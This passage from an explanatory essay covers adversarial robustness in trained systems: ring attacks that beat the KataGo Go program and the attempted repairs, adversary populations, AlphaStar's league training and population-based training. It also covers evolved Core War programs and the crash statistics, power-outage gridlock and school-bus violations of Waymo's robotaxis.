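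Machine learning has a close equivalent in self-play, where a program trains against copies of itself, so its opponent improves whenever it does. In theory, an idealised form of self-play ends at a Nash equilibrium, where, in a two-player game with a winner and a loser, each player's strategy is one that no opponent can exploit. Self-play produced programs that beat the best human players at Go, and one might expect them to be extremely hard to trick.

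### A losing pattern in Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, has a neural network that suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. Its search uses the network to explore possible continuations. Gradient training adjusts the network so that its suggestions match the moves the search selected and its estimates match the games' results. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines before each move.

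Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The program learned only from its own side of the games. During search, it predicted KataGo's replies by running KataGo's network, without access to the network's parameters. It started from random play and practised against early versions of KataGo, then stronger ones.

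The first attack tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points under the computer rules. The attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while it could still affect the result. The attacker lost all 1,000 games against this version.

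Repeating the training against the patched program produced a more serious attack. The new attacker leads KataGo into forming a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. The attacker won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo used 10 million visits per move, which takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

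In these games, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% until shortly before the end, and often dropped sharply just one move before the capture. More search helped somewhat, but the search uses the same network to evaluate the positions it reaches.

The attacker beats KataGo but loses to human amateurs, whom KataGo beats. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the attacker's games and learned to copy its method without computer help. Playing online, Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, and also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. Other people have since used the attack against several other leading Go programs.

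KataGo had been public since 2019, and many players used it for practice and analysis, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited this weakness before. Self-play had not exposed it either, perhaps because both copies of KataGo misjudged rings in the same way, so neither had learned to attack them. Gradient training alone probably doesn't explain the weakness, since the attacker was also trained by gradient and found it once its objective was to beat KataGo.

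### Three ways to repair it

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The original attacker soon lost almost every game. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the improved KataGo, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this repair and two others. The table includes Wang and colleagues' results for comparison:

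| Defending program | Attacker | Defender's visits per move | Games won by attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, before any repair | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| | Original ring attack | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on attack positions | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, same repair continued | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
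| KataGo, May 2024, more positions added | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| | Separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Program with a vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The December 2023 version of KataGo needs fewer than 512 visits to play at a superhuman level. The attackers differed between the rows, as did the KataGo versions, so the rows don't show that KataGo became weaker between May and December 2023.

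In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones, then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position. The training positions concerned rings, which this attack doesn't involve, so they offered no protection against it.

For the second repair, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an attacker against KataGo and training KataGo against that attacker. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. It learned to beat each new attacker in more than 95% of games at 256 visits. It also kept beating the earlier attackers. Tseng and colleagues attribute this to its training data, which still included games from all the previous rounds.

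Training against old attackers thus protected KataGo from old attacks, but new attackers still beat it. The new attackers all used some form of ring, in variations that people would find subtle and no harder to defend against. The training did make attacks less effective when KataGo searched more. The separately trained attacker won most games at 512 visits but very few at 4,096.

The third repair changed the network's architecture, a possible cause of the vulnerability. KataGo's network is convolutional, meaning that each layer combines information from neighbouring points. Its developer had suggested that such a network might determine whether a group is safe by a local rule that fails for large groups. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board directly. The program reached the level of top human players but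 was just as vulnerable. Even the original attacker, which had never played against a transformer, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits.

With convolution ruled out as the cause, Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely remaining candidate, because a program that meets only opponents like itself may explore too little. They suggest training on a much larger and more varied set of attacks. The main obstacle is computation, since finding the attacks in the nine rounds took 18 times as much computation as training the defence. These results only cover the period up to mid-2024, and later networks may be harder to beat.

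### Several adversaries at once

Adding opponents might close any gaps left by training against a single one. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) tested this with simulated robots. An adversary network added small disturbances to the robot's motor commands. The adversary's reward was the negative of the robot's, and both learned by gradient training. This is the same kind of min-max problem as in adversarial training for images, except that the adversary has to learn its disturbances.

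Vinitsky and colleagues explain the weakness of a single adversary with the example of a robot walking east in a side wind. If the adversary always pushes it south with a force of 1, the robot learns to cancel this by pushing north with a force of 1. It then drifts north in still air, and if the wind blows north with a force of 1, the total sideways force is 2, so training against the south wind has made the robot worse at handling a north one. If several adversaries push in different directions and the robot can't tell which one it will meet, it has to walk in a way that copes with any of them.

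In the experiments the researchers picked one adversary at random for each episode. They then tested the robots with friction raised at some parts of the body and lowered at others, which no adversary had produced in training. The table shows average reward over these tests:

| Training | Hopper | Cheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 472 | 5,592 | 2,908 |
| One adversary | 913 | 5,664 | 3,206 |
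| Three adversaries | 1,598 | 6,046 | 3,272 |
| Five adversaries | 1,565 | 6,406 | 3,203 |
| Domain randomization | 1,636 | 3,656 | 3,613 |

Training against several adversaries instead of one helped the one-legged Hopper most and made very little difference on Ant. Domain randomization did slightly better than adversaries on Hopper and clearly better on Ant, but it had the advantage of training on the same range of friction from which the researchers took the test values. On Cheetah, it did worst of all the methods with one friction range and best with another. In the first case, it learned to handle low friction by sacrificing performance in all other conditions, which can happen when the objective is an average over conditions.

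Vinitsky and colleagues also paired each robot with adversaries from other training runs. Robots trained with one adversary did well against their own and very badly against most others, whereas robots trained with three did about equally well against their own and unfamiliar ones. The improvement came from the diversity of the adversaries, since the method neither discarded weak adversaries nor stored old ones. The adversaries differed only through random starting parameters and chance events in training. On Hopper the benefit peaked at three adversaries, possibly because the total amount of training was fixed and each adversary got a smaller share as more were added.

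An adversary trained to beat the finished policy is a harder test than adversaries from another run. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) used this harder test in two simple games. In one of them, Laser Tag, two players score points by tagging each other with light beams. Self-play agents trained for 25 million steps, and a new attacker needed fewer than 15 million on average to start beating them. Attackers needed almost twice as much training to start beating, on average, an agent that had trained against 80 opponents. Because every opponent also had to train, this defence took 81 times as much computation as self-play for the same number of steps.

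The second game was Simple Push, in which one player knows which of two landmarks is the real target and the other has to work it out. Attackers succeeded against self-play agents only after Czempin and Gleave added a channel through which the players could send each other meaningless symbols. The symbols confused the trained player, though an ideal player would have ignored them. Training against two opponents gave good protection, and training against 16 did no better. Czempin and Gleave suspect that the number of opponents needed depends on how many broad strategies a game allows. If so, Go may need a great many, because it allows so many varieties of ring.

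### AlphaStar's league

The largest experiment with varied opponents was AlphaStar, which DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built to play StarCraft II. In this game, two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, and each sees only part of the map. Many strategies form a cycle in which each beats the next, as in rock-paper-scissors. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) explains that an agent that prefers rock and trains against itself will learn to play paper, then scissors, then rock again. It keeps beating its latest opponent but forgets how to beat earlier ones.

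Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe how AlphaStar first learned to imitate 971,000 recorded human games and then trained by policy gradient in a "league" with three kinds of agent:

- **Main agents** are the ones the researchers wanted to make strong. They played 35% of their games against current main agents, 50% against past players from the whole league, and 15% against old main agents they could no longer beat and past exploiters.
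- **Main exploiters** looked for weaknesses in the current main agents. Once one of them beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or ran out of time, the league stored a copy and reset the exploiter to its original human-like play.
- **League exploiters** looked for strategies that no player in the league could beat.

The league stored frozen copies of its agents as it went along, and had created almost 900 players after 44 days. A main agent was more likely to meet a past player it tended to lose to. If it beat a player with probability x, the chance of drawing that player was proportional to

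f(x) = (1 − x)^p

where a larger p concentrates the games on the hardest opponents. Suppose an agent beats 99 past players 99% of the time but always loses to one exploiter. Its average win rate is 98%, and if it drew opponents evenly, it would meet the exploiter in one game out of 100. With p = 2, the exploiter has a weight of 1 and the others have a combined weight of 99 × 0.01² = 0.0099, so the exploiter gets about 99% of these games. Vinyals and colleagues point out that an agent that pursues the average win rate may be easy to exploit, since rare but strong counter-strategies hardly affect the average. Their formula is a compromise between maximising the average and preparing for the worst opponent.

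To test the effect of memory, they trained main agents in a smaller setting without exploiters and tracked each agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions. This lowest rate averaged 46% under pure self-play and about 70% when training included past opponents. Pure self-play still gave a high overall rating, so the rating alone would not have revealed the forgetting. Training against past opponents helped agents remember how to beat old strategies, roughly as Lipton and colleagues' permanent danger buffer helped agents remember fatal mistakes.

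In the same smaller setting, adding main exploiters also raised the main agents' rating, from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it further to 1,824. On AlphaStar's rating scale, the total gain of 284 points corresponds to winning about 76% of games against agents trained without exploiters. But the opponents used to calculate these ratings included 20 league exploiters, which favours agents that trained with that kind of opponent.

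In the full league, main agents did better and better against 17 held-out opponents that had learned specific human strategies, such as an early attack with flying units. The main exploiters also became less successful over time, even though each reset gave them a new start. Playing against exploiters is closer to the test that KataGo failed, but how hard a test it is depends on how good the exploiters are at finding weaknesses. *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* reports that exploiters trained to pursue particular goals find weaknesses much better than AlphaStar's did.

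AlphaStar also played on the game's public server, where it ranked above 99.8% of active human players. It played under anonymous accounts, so its opponents had little chance to study it. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these games did not directly measure its resistance to repeated attempts to exploit it. Grzegorz Komincz, a professional player who had lost to an earlier version, said it still had weaknesses that a professional could spot.

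Selection by life and death played only a small part in this. The league reset some exploiters, but it never eliminated a main agent for losing, and it kept beaten players as future opponents. In nature, a successful predator or parasite can drive its rivals to extinction, and their way of attacking disappears with them. The prey may then lose a defence it no longer needs, as the island quolls did. A league can avoid this loss by storing every old opponent to train against.

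### What population-based training selects

Population-based training (PBT) does use selection, and Lehman and colleagues consider it promising. As described by Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, it trains a group of models in parallel and repeats four steps:

1. **Train.** Each model learns by gradient with its own settings, such as the step size. In the reinforcement learning experiments, this lasted between 1 and 10 million game steps.
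2. **Compare.** The algorithm ranks the models by their average reward in their last 10 episodes.
3. **Copy.** Each model in the bottom 20% takes over the parameters and settings of a random model from the top 20%.
4. **Alter.** The algorithm multiplies each copied setting by 1.2 or 0.8 at random, and training continues.

With 40 models, the eight worst would copy from the eight best at each comparison. Compared with simply trying many settings, this method raised average scores from 93% to 106% of human performance on a set of 3D tasks and from 147% to 181% on four Atari games. On the 3D tasks, copying parameters and adjusting settings worked better together than either did alone. Groups of 10 or fewer models gave less reliable results, because the method is greedy and a small group can get stuck.

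The models in this kind of population don't play against one another, and the procedure favours robustness only if the score measures it. Suppose a careful policy scores 100 points in every episode. A reckless one usually scores 105, but has a 1% chance per episode of a disaster that scores −10,000, so it averages about 4. Over 10 episodes, the reckless policy has a 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, chance of avoiding disaster. When it does, it ranks above the careful policy and other models copy it.

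Once all 40 models are reckless, about four of them will have had a disaster at each comparison. The algorithm ranks those models last and replaces them with copies of others that are equally reckless but happened to avoid a disaster, so the replacements don't make the population any less reckless.

Gradient training could do better here because it can use much more information about the danger than selection does. If an episode lasts 1,000 steps, each model goes through at least 1,000 episodes between comparisons and has about 10 disasters to learn from, while selection uses only the last 10 episodes.

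Engineers could change this by changing the score used for selection, which in PBT need not be the objective that the gradient improves. In machine translation, Jaderberg and colleagues selected models with higher BLEU scores, which measure how closely a translation matches human ones and which gradient methods usually can't optimise directly. Selection could also favour the models that do best in their worst few episodes, or against new attackers, although measuring this reliably takes many more than 10 episodes.

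### Evolved programs in Core War

Core War, a programming game from 1984, comes closer to a natural arms race. Two or more small programs, called warriors, run in the same circular memory of about 8,000 cells. The memory doesn't distinguish instructions from data, so a warrior can overwrite its opponent's code. It wins by making the opponent crash.

Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Red Queen*, evolved warriors using mutations written by a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, which received a warrior's code and instructions to improve it. They chose which versions to keep with MAP-Elites, the algorithm Cully and colleagues used to map robot gaits. Here it sorted warriors by how many parallel threads they started and how much of the memory they used, and kept the best of each type.

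The score rewards both staying alive and killing opponents. In a fight between two warriors, 2 points are spread evenly over time and split between the warriors still alive. If one dies halfway through, it ends with 0.5 points and the survivor with 1.5. Evolution then favours the warriors with the highest average over several fights with different random starts. A single death therefore lowers a warrior's average but does not end its lineage.

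Kumar and colleagues first evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 programs written by people. Of these human programs, 96% lost to or tied with at least one evolved warrior. But a typical evolved warrior could beat or tie only 28% of them, so each warrior had specialized against one opponent.

They then let the opponents change. Each run began with one human-written program. In the first round they evolved a warrior to beat it, and in each later round they evolved one to beat the recent champions. They did this 96 times from different starting programs, and tested the champions against 317 human-written programs not used in their evolution.

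Champions from later rounds could beat or tie more of these unseen programs, and one evolved warrior beat 80% of them outright. This improvement occurred whether a new warrior had to beat only the latest champion or several earlier ones too, so a changing opponent seems to be enough to produce some generality. Evolving warriors against up to 10 past champions instead of one did reduce the number of rock-paper-scissors cycles among the champions, by 77%.

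Diversity helped the search. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the map with a single slot that kept only the best warrior, evolution made less progress in each round, especially the later ones. As with the robot gaits, some mediocre warriors are useful because their descendants are better. Every version used selection, so comparing them can't show how much selection contributed. But warriors that the language model wrote without evolution beat only 1.7% of human programs on average, so repeated mutation and selection clearly added a great deal to what the model could do alone.

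Gradient training also contributed to this, because it produced the language model that wrote the mutations. Random changes to such programs usually break them. The model's knowledge of programming makes useful changes more likely, an advantage that natural mutation lacks.

Warriors from separate runs also tended to converge on similar behaviour, though their code stayed as varied as before. Kumar and colleagues compare this to the independent evolution of eyes in mammals and insects. The tendency was weak and showed up only across many runs. If it continued, the warriors might come to share weaknesses as well as strengths, and one new opponent could then beat them all.

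Testing against the 317 programs can't show how serious such weaknesses are, because people wrote those programs to win in general, not to beat these particular warriors. KataGo would also have done extremely well against 317 ordinary opponents. A harder test would freeze a champion, evolve new warriors solely to beat it, and measure how much computation that takes and whether the amount grows from round to round.

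## Self-driving cars and rare fatal events

People and trained programs both drive on the same public roads, where a mistake can kill. People were never selected for driving, because cars have existed for only a few generations. Drivers' eyesight, fear and sense of what others are about to do evolved for life at running speed, and they learn the rest through lessons and practice. Engineers have also designed roads, signs and speed limits around these abilities. Human driving is thus an example of evolved control under a large distribution shift, with a lot of help from learning and road design.

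Human driving is very reliable, at least per mile. *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*, from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), gives an estimated 36,640 traffic deaths in the United States in 2025, or 1.10 per 100 million miles driven. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) puts the rate at 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026. *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026*, from the National Safety Council, a non-profit organisation, puts it at 1.12 for the first half of the year.

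A rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles means one death every 91 million miles. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year for 50 years covers 600,000 miles, so there is about one death for every 150 such drivers. Nearly all drivers therefore learn to avoid fatal crashes without ever being in one.

### How many miles it takes

Suppose a fleet causes deaths independently of one another at a rate of r per mile. The chance of no deaths in n miles is then e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. So if a fleet has driven n miles without a death, the 95% upper bound on its death rate is about 3/n. To get this bound down to the human rate, the fleet needs

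n = 3 / 0.000000011 ≈ 272 million miles

without a single death. If deaths do occur, it needs more:

| Deaths so far | 95% upper bound on the rate | Miles needed to match the human rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 272 million |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 431 million |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 572 million |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 705 million |

Even a fleet with half the human death rate would probably fail this test, because it would average 1.5 deaths in 272 million miles and have only a 22% chance of having none. Smaller improvements are even harder to detect. A fleet with a death rate 20% below the human one would need to drive about 5 billion miles to have a 50% chance of showing that its rate is lower.

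These figures also hold only if the driver stays the same. Developers keep updating their software, so strictly speaking they have to gather the evidence again for each new version. The national rate includes motorways and country roads, which makes it a poor benchmark for a taxi that stays on city streets.

Real deaths are even less suitable for training. A fleet as safe as human drivers would produce one death to learn from every 91 million miles, and the next fatal crash might have a different cause. Less serious crashes are more common, but still rare compared with uneventful driving, and an algorithm can't learn from events missing from its sample. Developers therefore have to create dangerous situations artificially, and somebody or something has to choose which ones.

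### Other drivers as the danger

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) let simulated road users endanger one another. Their simulator, GIGAFLOW, puts up to 150 cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians on a map, all controlled by one small neural network. They trained the network with PPO over 1.6 billion km of simulated driving, using no human driving data. This took less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors.

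Each agent earns reward for reaching its destination and loses reward for behaviour such as collisions, red-light violations and harsh acceleration. The simulator randomises how much each of these counts for each agent, so some drive cautiously, others tend to run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic. An agent receives its own settings but not its neighbours', so it has to be ready for any of these driving styles. This gives one network much of the variety that Vinitsky and colleagues obtained by training several adversaries.

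At the human death rate, 1.6 billion km would include only about 11 deaths. GIGAFLOW's agents met far more danger than that because they crashed constantly at first and always had some reckless drivers around them. As they improved, however, most of the data became orderly driving that the network could already predict. The algorithm therefore discards samples in which the chosen action turned out about as well as expected, which can be up to 80% of the total. This gives new crashes more weight but, unlike Lipton and colleagues' danger buffer, doesn't preserve old ones.

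The finished policy beat specialised programs on three driving benchmarks without training on any of them. On one, which starts from recorded real traffic, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 short scenarios. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined each collision and judged that only five were both avoidable and the policy's fault. In most of the others, a simulated car swerved into the policy's car or the vehicles were already touching when the scenario began.

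In long simulated journeys, the agents averaged more than 3 million km between incidents. The study's figure for human drivers in the United States is 829,000 km per police-reported crash, and as little as 24,800 km per crash in San Francisco. But for this test the researchers reduced the random noise in the simulator and set every agent to prioritise safety, and all the other road users ran the same policy. KataGo also looked superhuman against copies of itself. A stricter test would train a new agent to cause crashes, as Wang and colleagues trained one to beat KataGo at Go.

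GIGAFLOW also gives its agents the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles directly, so they never have to interpret camera images. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) trains agents on simulated images instead. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) adds a small amount of human driving data to self-play. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports an attempt to reproduce GIGAFLOW's results with other software. The resulting policies did not perform as well, so it is unclear how easily others can match GIGAFLOW's reliability.

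In this approach, the researchers decide what can vary in the simulator, and the agents find the dangers within those limits. The agents can produce a driver going the wrong way or a jam in which nobody gives way, but they can't produce a flooded underpass unless someone adds flooding to the simulator.

### Concentrating the dangerous moments

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to test self-driving cars rather than train them. In its simulator, the surrounding vehicles mostly behave like those in recorded traffic, but at selected moments one of them makes a dangerous manoeuvre. A trained neural network determines which vehicle does this, when, and with what probability.

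This is a form of importance sampling, so each crash counts for less. Suppose a dangerous cut-in naturally occurs in one test drive out of 10,000, but the network makes it happen in half of them. Each crash after a cut-in is then given a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. If 1,000 test drives produce ten such crashes, the estimated natural rate is 10 × 0.0002/1,000, or two per million drives.

The network that chooses the manoeuvres was hard to train because, as with any learner of rare events, few of its actions affected the outcome. Feng and colleagues call this the "curse of rarity". They cut the uneventful moments out of the training data and joined the remaining ones together. In a preliminary experiment, where the network had to cause as many crashes as possible, this removed 99.3% of the time steps. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm made no progress on the full data but succeeded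 on what was left.

On a simulated two-lane highway, the crash rate rose about 20,000-fold, from 0.000000158 to 0.00321 per test drive. A reliable estimate of the car's natural crash rate took about 91,000 test drives instead of 190 million. Feng and colleagues also tested a real car on two tracks, where it had to react to traffic that appeared only in its software.

In this method, a trained adversary chooses when to create danger, but only through actions that drivers in the recorded traffic might take. The method can therefore measure the risk from rare combinations of familiar behaviour very efficiently, but it cannot measure the risk from events that the traffic model leaves out.

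Generative models can fill some of this gap by producing video of scenes that no car has recorded, such as a street full of escaped zebras. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues see promise in combining self-play with simulated camera images based on real data. If an engineer describes the scene in words, the method covers only the dangers the engineer thought to ask for. If the model generates scenes at random, its training footage largely determines which scenes are likely. In either case, a convincing picture of a flooded road doesn't guarantee that the simulated car will float or brake as a real one would.

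### The record on real roads

When Feng and colleagues wrote their paper, they considered self-driving cars significantly less safe than human drivers. That has changed for at least one fleet. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares its crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault:

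| Outcome of the crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The counts follow from Waymo's published differences and percentages. The intervals come from modeling Waymo's crash count with a Poisson distribution, which is standard for counts of independent events, and treating the human figure as exact.

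The reduction varies widely by type of crash. Human drivers would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and Waymo had 15. For crashes that injured pedestrians, the figures are 93 and 7, and for cyclists 65 and 9. The reduction was smaller for rear-end crashes, where Waymo had 88 injury crashes compared with an expected 169. These make up nearly half of all its injury crashes. A careful driver can't do much about being hit from behind, although stopping unexpectedly may make it more likely.

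A fleet would need to drive 272 million miles without a death to match the national death rate, and Waymo's mileage is almost exactly that. But Waymo doesn't report deaths separately and says it has too few miles for a statistically meaningful comparison. It instead offers simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. Its system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver.

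All of this comes from Waymo itself, although it publishes the crash data and uses peer-reviewed methods. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an independent research organisation, also found a large reduction. Its study, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers removed duplicate reports and incidents too minor for an ordinary person to report to the police. That left 64 crashes, 68% fewer than human drivers would have had. Because there were so few crashes, chance alone makes the size of the reduction uncertain, with a range of roughly 59% to 75%. Injury crashes were down by 81%, close to Waymo's own figure.

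The two sources differ more for San Francisco, where IIHS found 35% fewer reportable crashes and Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. They measured different outcomes over different periods, and Waymo also weights the human crash rate toward the areas where its cars drive most, which tend to be busier and more dangerous. Both studies rely on mileage that Waymo chose to publish. Other companies publish none, so outsiders cannot calculate how often their driverless cars crash.

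The human average also includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. That average is the right benchmark for deciding whether robotaxis make the streets safer. Sober, attentive drivers would be a better benchmark for comparing trained and evolved control, but nobody knows how many miles they drive.

The Waymo fleet is also not a pure example of gradient training, because engineers wrote some of its rules and the cars can contact a human for help in unusual situations. Its record still shows that a system built largely by people who anticipated dangers can be much safer than the average human driver in ordinary city traffic. The comparison leaves out freeways, and none of the five areas gets appreciable snow.

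### The night the lights went out

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut the power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and traffic lights stopped working across much of the city. According to Fortune (2025), some Waymo cars stopped abruptly before the intersection with their hazard lights blinking, while others stopped in the middle of it, so other drivers had to swerve around them. Waymo suspended its service and resumed it a day later, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

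Waymo had planned for dark traffic lights. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) explains that the company's software treats one as a four-way stop, but that a car will occasionally ask for confirmation before it proceeds. The company said its cars successfully handled 7,000 dark signals on the day of the power failure. In its own account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo attributes the gridlock mainly to the scale of the outage and the number of disabled lights.

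A procedure that works for one car can fail when hundreds of cars use it at once. Suppose remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute and normally receive 10, so every car gets a quick reply. If a power cut raises requests to 50 a minute, 300 cars will be waiting after ten minutes, many of them in the road. The waiting cars then block others, which may also need help.

Lehman and colleagues define robustness to unforeseen events as succeeding or at least failing gracefully, and a power cut is one of their examples of such an event. Stopping is a fairly graceful failure for a single car that can't work out what to do, but not for a whole fleet in a city where ambulances and fire engines also need the streets.

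### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off with its red lights flashing. These stops happen every school day, but the accidents they are meant to prevent are rare and terrible. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo car in Georgia failed to stop properly. In December, Waymo announced a voluntary software recall and said it believed its recent updates had been sufficient. It declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

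Ekbatani (2026) reports in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that Austin's school district had confirmed 24 violations, including one on 12 January 2026, after both the update and the recall. Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety, concluded in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall had not fully solved the problem.

The incident on 12 January also involved a human error. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, found that a remote worker in Michigan answered "No" to a question from the car, which then drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out. In all, six vehicles passed the bus, including a passenger vehicle following the Waymo, and there was no crash.

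A safety record based on crashes would miss such a fault. Even if none of the 24 violations had injured anyone, the chance of injury per violation could still be as high as about 12%. To detect the fault before a child gets hurt, someone has to count violations, as the Austin district did.

### When every car has the same fault

In both cases many cars made the same mistake because they all ran the same software. The average number of failures doesn't show how much this matters. If 1,000 cars each have a one-in-1,000 chance per day of stopping in the road, an average of one car stops per day, whether or not the failures are independent. If the failures are independent, about one car stops on a typical day, and more than ten stop on only about one day in 100 million. If the failures share a single cause, no cars stop on 999 days out of 1,000, and all 1,000 stop on the remaining day.

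Most real fleets fall somewhere in between. If p is each car's chance of failing, N the number of cars, and ρ the correlation between any two cars' failures, the variance of the number that fail is

N · p · (1 − p) · [1 + (N − 1) · ρ]

With 1,000 cars, a correlation of 0.01 between failures makes the variance in the number of failures about 11 times as large as if they were independent. Human drivers' failures are also correlated, since fog or a holiday weekend affects many drivers at once. But drivers differ in experience and temperament, so when traffic lights go out, some will hesitate and others will go first.

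This also weakens the statistical case for safety. The intervals in the table assume that crashes happen independently, which is reasonable for ordinary collisions because they occur one at a time in different places. For citywide emergencies, the relevant sample size is the number of emergencies, and 271 million miles may include only a handful. In Haaland and Botero's terms, the scope of such an event is close to the whole local fleet, and a good record in normal years is weak evidence of how the fleet would perform in one.

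An advantage of a shared policy is that a correction can reach every car at once. Waymo announced an update for its entire fleet within days of the power cut, whereas a human driver who learns something from a blackout can't pass it on to every other driver in the city. But the school bus case shows that a quick update may not fully fix the problem, and any new fault in an update also reaches every car.

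### Driving in a new country

In January 2025, Lehman and colleagues wrote that it seemed "exceedingly ambitious" to train a driving policy only in the United States and then use it in the United Kingdom without further training. People, they noted, regularly drive abroad, though with some discomfort.

Two weeks later, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues posted the GIGAFLOW results, which bear directly on this claim. One of their three benchmarks uses recorded traffic from places that drive on the right and places that drive on the left. The policy outperformed the previous best program on that benchmark without any real driving data, local or otherwise. It had learned on variants of eight artificial maps with 136 km of road in total. The recorded scenes also included wrong or missing traffic-light states and obstacles that appeared at the last moment, although training had included only simple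 noise.

However, the policy had probably already driven on the left in training. The simulator randomly stretched, skewed and mirrored its maps, and mirroring a road with traffic on the right moves the traffic to the left. Deliberately or not, the designers had included left-hand driving in the training, an approach that Lehman and colleagues call anticipate-and-train, and it worked in this case.

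The benchmark also leaves out much of the difficulty of driving abroad. Each scenario lasts only seconds, the policy receives a ready-made description of its surroundings instead of reading foreign road signs, and the scoring ignores red-light violations. *TerraZero* (2026), a later study of self-play driving, calls GIGAFLOW the most comprehensive demonstration of the approach but lists GIGAFLOW's reliance on artificial maps as a limitation. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* sets an eventual goal of using its policies on real streets in Tartu, Estonia, which would be a much harder test.

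Waymo's expansion provides evidence from real roads about a milder shift, from one American city to another. In Atlanta, the newest area in the comparison and the one with the fewest miles, Waymo's cars had 0.81 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 6.44 for human drivers. They had no serious-injury crashes in 8.6 million miles, but human drivers would have had only about two over that distance, so this could easily be luck.

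People also have training before they drive in a new country. A visitor from Chicago who rents a car in London has usually driven for years, knows that the British drive on the left, and can read the signs. A fair comparison would give the driving program the same information.
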